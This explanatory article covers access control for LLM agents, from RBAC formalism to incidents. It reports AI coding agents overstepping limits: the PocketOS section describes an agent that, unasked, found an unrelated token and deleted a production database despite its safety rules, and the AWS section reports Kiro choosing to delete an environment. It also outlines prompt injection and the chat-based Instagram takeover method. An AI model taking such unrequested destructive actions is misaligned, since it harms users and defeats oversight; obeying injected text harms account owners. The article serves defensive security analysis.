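# Role-based access control for LLM agents, and limiting high-privilege actions to verified inputs

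## What roles, privileges and language-model agents are

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method for deciding who may do what in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "accountant" or "database maintainer", and people and programs get permissions only through the roles they hold. Organisations have used RBAC since the 1990s to control what employees and ordinary software can do. They now also apply it to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an LLM agent, the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example to answer customers' email, repair code or look after a database.

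Access control matters most for high-privilege actions, which can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as deleting data, moving money, changing access rights or publishing software. An agent chooses these actions based on text that may be mistaken or come from an attacker. One safeguard is to use roles to limit which actions the agent can take at all. Another is to let a high-privilege action run only on verified input, meaning data that has passed a suitable check outside the model. Both ideas are much older than language models, and some of their assumptions fit agents badly.

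### How an agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a person. In one example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file.

The program around the model first assembles a context, a sequence of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model continues that sequence. A plain chatbot would answer at this point, but an agent's model can also produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. In this example, the first call would name the mailbox search and give the event as the search term. Ordinary code, not the model, executes each call. It parses the call, runs the search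 and appends the text of the matching emails to the context. The model then continues the longer sequence with another call, perhaps to open a message or write the file, and the process repeats until the model produces a final reply.

To run the search, the code has to present a credential (a password, key or token) that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The server cannot distinguish between requests from a person, a fixed program and a language model. If the token permits deletion, the server carries out any deletion request made with it. An agent can therefore do whatever its credentials permit, regardless of what its developer intended. The natural place to check a tool call is after the model outputs it and before it is executed. The code that does this, called the enforcement point, sits outside the model and allows or refuses each call.

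### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

By the second turn of the loop, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of emails that anyone could have written. Developers mark these passages so that the model can tell them apart, and AI companies train models to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over text that a tool returns. But the marks are part of the sequence that the model processes, and training only makes the desired behaviour more likely. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system that its security depends on. In conventional systems, that part behaves predictably. For example, a hardware setting that stops a processor from executing a region of memory as code works every time, so engineers can rely on it. When the trusted part is a language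 model, a rule such as "never do X" holds with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. A monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that it fails to refuse.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could get it executed. The remedy was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never become part of the command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told the software-security firm ReversingLabs that no equivalent exists for a model's context, because instructions and data share one channel, and that each countermeasure makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out.

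Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository. The indirect form is usually more worrying for agents because the attacker needs no account on the system and may only need to send the victim an email.

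Christodorescu and colleagues explain that ignoring every instruction in retrieved content would break useful agents. A tool's documentation, for example, is external text whose purpose is to change how the agent behaves. Or suppose a user asks for a summary of an issue (a problem report) on the software-hosting platform GitLab. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. Text on the page has changed the task in a way that helps the user. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how far it changes the task. A web browser faces a comparable problem with the scripts that pages load, but it knows the address each script came from and confines the script in a sandbox. Current agents mostly lack reliable information about the source of an instruction, and their means of confining its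 effects are at best probabilistic.

### The RBAC model

David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set out role-based access control (RBAC) in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). They argued against the common practice of letting each file's owner decide who else could use it. They thought this was a poor fit for companies and civilian agencies, where the organisation owns the information and access should depend on a person's job. In *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996), Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues formalised the idea in the way most later work uses.

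The basic model has three sets: users U, roles R and permissions P. A user can be a person or a program, so an agent's account counts as one. A permission is the approval of an operation on an object, for instance "delete" on "customer record". Two relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment: (u, r) is in UA if user u holds role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment: (p, r) is in PA if role r carries permission p.

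Both relations are many-to-many. Users get permissions only through roles, which makes the scheme easy to administer. When somebody changes jobs, the administrator edits that person's roles without changing the roles' permissions.

Users act through sessions. A session s belongs to one user, and it has a set of active roles, active(s), which may contain only roles that the user holds. The access check is then a single condition:

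allow(s, p) if and only if there is a role r in active(s) such that (p, r) ∈ PA.

In words, a request passes if some active role carries the permission. Suppose an online shop defines three roles.

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Viewer | read order |
| Refund clerk | read order; issue refund |
| Administrator | read order; delete customer record |

The shop's support agent holds the viewer and refund clerk roles. Dana, an engineer, holds the administrator role. The agent opens a session with only the viewer role active and asks to read an order. The request passes because the viewer role has that permission. The agent then asks to issue a refund. This request fails because the viewer role lacks that permission, even though the agent also holds the refund clerk role, which has it. The same request passes if the agent opens a new session with the refund clerk role active. A request to delete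 a customer record fails in every session the agent can open because neither of its roles has that permission.

Two variations on the example show how an agent can cause harm despite role checks. In the first, a developer in a hurry connects the agent with Dana's credential. The session now belongs to Dana and the administrator role is active, so the deletion goes through. The formal model works correctly, but the assignment is wrong. In the second, the assignments are right and the refund clerk role is active, but injected text in an incoming email leads the agent to refund an order to a fraudster. The check allows this request too, because it considers only the session and the permission, not the reason for the request or whether the data in it is true. Roles limit the damage to what the permitted actions can do, but they don't prevent misuse of those actions.

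Sandhu and colleagues extended the basic model in two ways. The first is a role hierarchy, a partial order on R in which r ≥ r′ means that r inherits the permissions of r′. If the shop declares administrator ≥ refund clerk ≥ viewer, it can attach "read order" only to the viewer role, and the other two will inherit it. This saves work, but it can also widen access unintentionally. For example, Dana can issue refunds under the hierarchy, which she could not do in the table.

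The second extension is a set of constraints. The best known is separation of duty, which requires that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone. Static separation of duty bars any user from holding two conflicting roles, such as "creates payments" and "approves payments". Dynamic separation of duty lets a user hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. Both forms assume that the two parties will not fail in the same way at the same time, which is usually a reasonable assumption for two employees. But if two agents run the same model and read the same email, a passage that steers one could also steer the other, and the approval would then add little protection.

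Roles are also coarse. A rule such as "refund only orders that belong to the customer who opened this ticket" is hard to express with roles unless every customer gets a separate one, and large organisations that do this end up with more roles than they can manage. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request from attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances. An ABAC rule could permit a refund if the requester belongs to the support department, the order's owner matches the ticket's owner, the amount is below 100 dollars and the shop is open. A role can be one of these attributes, so the two schemes combine easily. However, ABAC is harder to audit. An auditor can see what a refund clerk can do by reading one row of the table above, but has to work through the conditions to learn what a set of attribute rules permits. The conditions are also reliable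 only if the attribute values they receive are correct.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The RBAC model does not specify which permissions a role should have. The standard answer is least privilege, which goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a user or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents well, because they can do harm even without an attacker. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed in between.

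Both principles are harder to follow with agents than with ordinary programs. A conventional app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and anyone can check the list against the code. An agent's job changes with each user request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes again, and by now the agent's context contains text from the page, which may be hostile and shouldn't influence the new permissions. A fixed role for "the GitLab agent" has to cover all the tasks its users might plausibly set, so it grants more permissions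 than any single task needs.

The difficulty with complete mediation is deciding where to put the check. An agent that operates a browser by clicks and keystrokes issues requests such as "click at this position", and a rule about screen positions cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. The check has to examine requests that identify the action, either calls to a named function with arguments or the messages that the browser sends to the website.

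Even a program with well-chosen permissions can misuse them on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A timesharing company offered its customers a compiler, which had permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler did, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

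A confused deputy is a program that has its own authority and can be used by someone who lacks that authority. Every access check in Hardy's story worked as designed. The flaw was that the compiler had two kinds of authority, its own and its customer's, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was to have the customer pass the compiler both the name of a file and the customer's own authority to write to it, which the compiler then uses.

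An agent that reads email for its owner is a deputy in the same position, with the sender of an email in the customer's place. Its position is in some ways worse, because Hardy's customer could only supply a file name where one was expected, while the sender of an email can influence which tools the agent uses, with what arguments and in what order. Hardy's remedy only partly solves the problem. If a company's agent acts for each employee with that employee's own permissions, no employee can use it to reach a colleague's files. But an attacker who injects text into an employee's email needs only the permissions that employee already has, such as reading the mailbox and sending messages from it.

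### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, treats agents with too much power as a distinct category of vulnerability. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the vulnerability as whatever allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, regardless of what made the model go wrong. The trigger can be prompt injection, or an error by a poorly performing model or by a good one that received a badly written request. Nobody can rule out model mistakes, so the definition usefully focuses on why they have consequences.

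OWASP names three such reasons:

- *Excessive functionality*: the agent has tools that its purpose does not require. A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and installs a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them.
- *Excessive permissions*: the tool is the right one, but its credential allows too much. An extension that only reads data connects to the database under an identity that can also insert, change and delete records.
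- *Excessive autonomy*: the agent takes a high-impact action with no independent check. An extension deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

OWASP describes one scenario in which all three are present. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail, using an extension that can also send messages. Text injected into an attacker's email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any of three remedies would have prevented this: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only credential, or a rule that the owner must review each message and press "send". The first two don't limit an assistant that only has to summarise mail. Manual review requires the owner's attention for every message, and it works only as long as the owner keeps reading. If the assistant also had to answer mail, review would be the only usable remedy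 of the three.

OWASP also advises developers to implement authorisation in the downstream systems, such as the mail server or the database, rather than rely on a model to decide whether an action is allowed. Every request that reaches those systems through an extension should be checked against policy, which is complete mediation again. Text in the model's context that may have corrupted a request could also corrupt the model's decision about whether to allow it. That text does not affect a database's refusal to let a read-only account delete records. OWASP says that logging and rate limits reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it.

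OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications and third in the 2026 edition, published in August, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still makes up three-quarters of each entry's score and the incident data one-quarter, because the leaders did not want a single noisy year to override the vote. The rank therefore mainly reflects expert concern and does not measure how often incidents occur. For excessive agency, the vote and the incident data agreed, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

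They differed sharply on two other entries that bear on agents. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would look the same if attackers had seldom tried, or if victims had recorded their losses without tracing the text that caused them, and the data cannot separate these possibilities. Practitioners voted misinformation, OWASP's heading for false or misleading output that looks credible, near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top. Invicti quotes the document's explanation that once output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Limits on an agent's permissions are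 therefore worth having even in a company that expects no attacks.

The 2026 edition's general advice is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, rather than trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees in principle but fears the industry will respond by adding more and more gates and approval steps. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, and that nobody can approve behaviour before it exists. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This seems too hasty as an argument against access checks. An enforcement point does not need to foresee what an agent will do, because it rules on each request as it arrives, and a read-only credential stops a deletion whether or not anyone imagined it. Fast feedback also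 comes too late for irreversible actions. Maccherone's point has more force for actions that a role permits but that are wrong in the particular case, because another gate of the same kind would not help.

### Verified input

The fraudulent refund in the shop example is an action of that sort. The agent was allowed to issue refunds but had no good reason to issue this one. A verified input is data whose source or content has passed a check that is made outside the deciding model and is adequate for the action the data will trigger. Suppose the agent extracts an order number from an email and requests a refund. The number is still unverified, because a stranger may have supplied it. Ordinary code can look up the order, confirm that it belongs to the signed-in customer and that the refund does not exceed what the customer paid, and send the money only to the card used for the purchase. The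 shop can then act on the number even if the entire email was hostile.

A check on the source establishes who supplied the data, and a check on the content establishes whether it is correct. Some actions need both, because a signed-in customer can still ask for a refund on somebody else's order. The check has to run outside the deciding model, so a prompt asking that model whether the request looks genuine does not meet the definition. The check also has to be adequate for the action. Proof that someone can receive mail at an address is enough to start a newsletter subscription, but not to change who controls a bank account. No formula determines what is adequate. It takes judgment, which integrity models, the formal theory of trusted and untrusted data, make explicit.

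Researchers can measure whether a safeguard of either kind works and how much useful behaviour it prevents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Some of the tools' results contain injected instructions. The benchmark measures how often an agent finishes its user's task and how often the injected instructions succeed.

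## Deletions under over-broad credentials: AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS

An agent can do serious damage without anyone attacking it. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer went down after engineers let a coding agent make changes to it, according to press accounts. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small software company. In both cases the credential permitted more than it should have, which OWASP would class as excessive agency. Amazon concluded that its access controls were at fault, not AI. That explanation is largely right, but it covers less than Amazon claimed.

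### The Cost Explorer outage

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use Cost Explorer to track their spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings in which a service runs. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

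Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February. It confirmed that Cost Explorer had been disrupted in one of its 39 regions, but attributed this to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual work. It added that no customer had enquired about the interruption and that AWS now requires peer review for production access. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

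The two accounts overlap more than the rebuttal's tone suggests. Both describe an outage of one service in mainland China, an AI tool in use at the time (Amazon called this a coincidence) and an engineer with too much access. They differ on what to call the cause. Amazon described the event as brief but gave no duration in its rebuttal, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. So does the most important claim, that Kiro chose the deletion. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this. Amazon sharply disputed other parts of the story and had good reason to dispute this one if it was false, so the lack of a denial makes the claim more credible but does not confirm it.

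The alleged second incident is less clear. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in another disruption in recent months, this one involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first told the newspaper that the second event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon therefore seems to accept that there was an event and to deny only that it happened at AWS. Without an account of what Q Developer did or whose permissions it used, the incident cannot support an argument on either side.

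Amazon's phrase "a misconfigured role" suggests that the role had too many permissions, rather than that the engineer had the wrong role, but the company has not said which permission was excessive. If the newspaper's sources are right, it was the permission to delete Cost Explorer's production environment. Without it, Kiro could still have proposed and attempted the deletion, but AWS's systems would have refused the request.

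Amazon also did not say what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or may have configured Kiro to proceed without asking, in which case no person reviewed the deletion before it ran. The senior employee's remark that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" suggests the second. In either case, the permissions attached to the engineer's role would have allowed the command.

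### The PocketOS deletion

The second case is better documented because the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, published the details in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, and it rents servers and storage from Railway, a hosting company. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, the environment where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway.

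To carry out the deletion, the agent looked for a Railway API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the function name `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume, which held PocketOS's production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, but it could do anything in the account. He writes that nothing on Railway's token-creation screen warned him of this, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. He concludes that Railway's API had no role-based access control and that every token was "effectively root", a reference to the account with full control of a computer.

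In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes part of this. Railway offered several levels of access. An account token works in every workspace the user belongs to, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project, which the user can narrow to one environment. Users can also grant selected permissions to outside applications through OAuth. The token in question was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required.

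Crane was therefore wrong that every token was equivalent to root, but a narrower token would not necessarily have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting where a token works, not which operations it can perform there. If Crane had picked the narrowest kind and tied it to production, because customers' domains point there, the token would not have worked in other projects or in staging. By Abdelwahab's description, it could still have deleted the production volume. A role for managing domains needs permission to add and remove domains. Withholding volumeDelete on the production volume would have prevented the harm, and none of the tasks Crane created the token for required that permission.

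Denying the agent access to the file that held the token would have prevented this deletion, but the token would have remained just as dangerous in the hands of anyone else who found it. A user in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, remarked that customers are safe as long as they don't keep a production key "in a random file". But developers do leave keys in files, and coding agents read files as part of their work, so it is safer to assume that an agent will find any key left there.

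Staging and production were separate in name, but the token worked in both. The request identified the volume by a code that did not indicate the environment, so Railway's servers could not detect that a job in staging was about to destroy production data. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the action. Whatever the cause, Railway would have refused the request if the credential had been restricted to staging. The agent's reply also listed the safety rules in its instructions, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but these rules did not prevent the deletion.

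The deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

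He published his account some 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since restored the database and that PocketOS is running again with all its data. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer sets up backups, and these had survived. They looked unavailable in Railway's interface because the deletion had spread to the backup records. If Railway's account is right, PocketOS got its three months of bookings back, and the lasting loss was the work and disruption of those days. PocketOS was lucky, since its own arrangements had left it with only the old copy.

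The customer could have undone the same deletion within 48 hours if it had been made through Railway's web dashboard, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now have the same 48-hour delay, and Abdelwahab says that the company also delays the deletion of backups. These changes don't remove the permission to delete, so an agent with an account token can still take a customer's database out of service, but the customer then has two days to notice and reverse it.

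### Could a person have done the same?

Many people who read Crane's post sided against him. Baba Aissa (2026) takes its headline from their verdict, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, gave a more useful version of this view in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. He said that the agent had not gone rogue but had "guessed wrong with root access", and that the thing to explain was why it had production credentials at all. Amazon similarly argues in its defence that if a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, the role is to blame and the AI is incidental.

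This is right about what was possible, since an access check applies the same rules to a person and a model. People have made such mistakes at AWS. AWS reported at the time that in December 2012 someone mistakenly ran a maintenance process that deleted production data belonging to its load-balancing service, which spreads traffic across servers. In February 2017, according to AWS, an authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from the storage service S3, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare-technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

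This does not mean that the error was equally likely with a person and an agent. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates for either, so outsiders cannot check. Later evidence is suggestive at best. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. Crane lists other cases in which Cursor agents destroyed files despite instructions to stop. His list shows that such errors recur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

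Even if agents and engineers made mistakes at the same rate, agents would pose more risk because they take more actions. Let q be the probability that any one action is a mistaken attempt at a destructive operation. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, an engineer who takes 100 actions under an over-broad role has about a 1% chance of making the mistake, while an agent that takes 10,000 actions under the same role has a 63% chance. These numbers are invented, but taking more actions raises the chance of a mistake whatever the error rate. Abdelwahab observes that agents on Railway work faster and take more turns than people do, and according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's management had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. A misconfigured role that people used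 for years without harm may soon cause harm once agents inherit it. If the role lacks the permission, however, every attempt fails. This supports Amazon's remedy of tighter access but undermines its claim that the presence of an AI tool was a coincidence.

The mistakes also seem to differ in kind. The AWS employees of 2012 and 2017 made slips, in which they meant to do one thing and did another. The Cursor agent chose the wrong deletion and then carried it out as chosen, as did Kiro if the Financial Times's sources are right. Safeguards against slips may do little to prevent this. Requiring the user to type the name of the volume makes a person look at the name, but an agent that has already chosen the volume can supply it. Crane seems to have seen this, because he asks for confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message to the owner.

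The agent's speed probably mattered more before the PocketOS deletion than during it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports a later case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An ordinary script deletes files as quickly, and a person who pasted the PocketOS command into a terminal would have destroyed the volume just as fast. But a person without a suitable token would first have had to search for one, read where it came from, look up the name of the function and copy the volume's identifier, and might have noticed at several of these points that something was wrong. Railway said that "A human hesitates before a bad command." That is an impression from a company with its own part in the incident to explain, and the S3 employee of 2017 evidently did not hesitate long enough. Still, an agent can go through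 the same steps before anyone watching has read the first of them, which leaves a person less chance to intervene.

Amazon's comparison is weakest on peer review. After the 2012 deletion, SiliconANGLE reported, AWS changed its access controls to require specific approval through its change-management process for any modification to the load-balancing data. So AWS knew long before Kiro that permission alone was a poor safeguard for production data. The Financial Times reported that a second approval was also the norm in 2025. If so, an engineer following the usual process could have caused the same deletion only if a colleague had made the same mistake or missed it. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* accepts that Amazon's argument is technically defensible, but objects that a developer would have had to answer to a colleague, while Kiro had nobody to check its decision.

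By the newspaper's account, this engineer did not need a second approval, so the same commands typed by hand would have escaped review too. Amazon's argument therefore holds for that engineer with that role. It fails as a comparison between Kiro and the way AWS staff normally change production systems, because staff normally have a reviewer as well as a role, and the agent was given only the role. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile the new safeguards with the claim of user error. The safeguards are consistent with a diagnosis of faulty access control, since mandatory review is a form of access control. They fit less well with blaming a user, because a rule for everyone who touches production corrects a gap in the organisation's controls rather than one engineer's mistake.

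PocketOS had a comparable gap, although Crane mentions no reviewer. There the human safeguard was the dashboard's 48-hour delay, which the agent bypassed by using the API. A person could have sent the same API request, but would more naturally have deleted the volume through the dashboard and could have undone the mistake the next day.

How much AWS's new rule adds depends on who reviews and how carefully. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey covered code rather than production commands, and SonarSource has an interest in the result because it sells code-checking software. Still, the results suggest that people skip checks they believe in when those checks are optional. AWS addresses that problem by making review compulsory, but The Stack noted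 that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access by agents as well as engineers.

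## Meta's support assistant and unverified account owners

Unlike the deletions that agents caused at AWS and PocketOS, the Instagram account takeovers in the spring of 2026 involved deliberate misuse. Strangers took over thousands of accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach a new email address to an account they did not own. They needed no stolen password or token, and the assistant did for them what Meta had built it to do for the real owners.

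### How the takeovers worked

Meta needed a faster way to help people locked out of Instagram, who could wait weeks for help, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes. It announced its support assistant in December 2025 and extended it in March to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. The first report of the assistant's abuse, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, appeared on 1 June.

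The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* describes a video of the method that circulated on X. The attacker first used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the owner's usual location, then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the target's account. In a video that 404 Media saw, the message began "Just link my new email address", gave the target's username and promised to send the code. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, the attacker copied it into the chat, and the assistant displayed a "Reset Password" button. The attacker then chose a new password. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

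Meta describes the sequence slightly differently. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, the company's lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that the system sent a password reset link, rather than a code, to an address not previously associated with the account. The attackers may have used more than one method. In both versions, the link or code that gave access to the account went to an address the attacker had supplied.

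### What the code proved

A one-time code tests whether the person who returns it can read messages sent to a particular address. The attacker could, because the new address was the attacker's own. Returning the code did not show that the attacker owned the Instagram account.

The same code would have been good evidence if the system had sent it somewhere else. Write controls(x, e) for "person x can read messages sent to address e" and owns(x, a) for "person x owns account a". Let contacts(a) be the addresses and phone numbers that the owner saved before the request. A returned code establishes controls(x, e), and the system needs one more condition to infer ownership:

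controls(x, e) and e ∈ contacts(a) → good evidence of owns(x, a).

An ordinary recovery flow meets this condition because the system takes e from the account's own record. The table shows what happens when an impostor tries each flow.

| Step | Code goes to a contact on file | Code goes to an address the requester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Requester names an account | Anyone can do this | Anyone can do this |
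| System compares locations | Impostor passes with a VPN | Impostor passes with a VPN |
| System sends the code | Owner receives it | Impostor receives it |
| Requester returns the code | Impostor fails | Impostor passes |
| Requester sets a new password | Impostor never gets this far | Impostor takes over the account |

Meta's system verified the email address in the request but not the requester. Verifying the address is still worthwhile because it catches typing errors, and a signed-in owner who wants to change addresses should have to pass the same test. But the requester must first prove ownership of the account.

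MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) suggests that the assistant treated location as proof of ownership, which would explain why the attackers used VPNs. It adds that the system sometimes asked for a selfie, which attackers got past using AI. Location is useful for deciding when to question a login, but a familiar location is a poor reason to hand over an account, since anyone who knows roughly where the owner lives can imitate it. In a March post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had claimed that its AI could prevent takeovers by noticing a combination of signs, including access from a new location, which an attacker using a VPN in the right city would not show.

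If the service sends codes only to contacts on file, an owner who has lost the old mailbox fails the check just as an impostor would. Such owners are among those who most need a recovery service. They have to offer other evidence that dates from before the lockout, such as a second contact or a device that is still signed in. Some will have none, and the service must then either turn away real owners or accept evidence that an impostor could forge. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that Meta told the New York Times its automated support had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% last year. A stricter check would probably reduce that gain.

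### Why "account holder" is too coarse a role

A support assistant that serves every user needs permission to change any account, but each user should be able to change only their own. An impostor has no rights over the account named in the request. If the account system checks only the assistant's permissions, the impostor can use all of them, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

Assigning the requester a role would not have solved this. Suppose Meta defined a role called "account holder" with the permission "change email address". An attacker with an Instagram account would also hold that role. The RBAC check would allow the request because the permission doesn't specify whose email address can be changed. A separate role for each account would bring back the problem of too many roles to manage.

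Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) instead records who owns which account. The system keeps a set T of triples, each consisting of a person, a relation and an object, and looks for the right one when a request arrives:

allow(x, change email, a) if and only if (x, owner, a) ∈ T.

The approach spread with social networks, where access often depends on who is connected to whom. Access can also depend on a chain of relations. If Lena belongs to a shop's marketing team and the team manages the shop's account, the system can let her post from that account until she leaves the team.

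Account recovery is difficult for any such scheme because the system does not yet know who is making the request. The safe default is to assume that someone who has not signed in has no relation to any account, and therefore to refuse every change. Once that person enters a code sent to a contact on file, the system can treat the session as the owner's, for that account only. Accepting an impostor at this step is especially damaging because every later check will treat them as the owner.

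Object-level authorisation is a check on whether a requester may act on a particular object. *AuthProbe* (2026) formally defines a failure of this check as a case where a request with a user's credentials and an object's identifier returns the object, even though the user is not entitled to it. The definition also fits the Instagram takeovers if the request changes the object's email address or password instead of returning the object. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same failure in a shop's public chatbot, which looks up an order by its number although no code checks who placed it.

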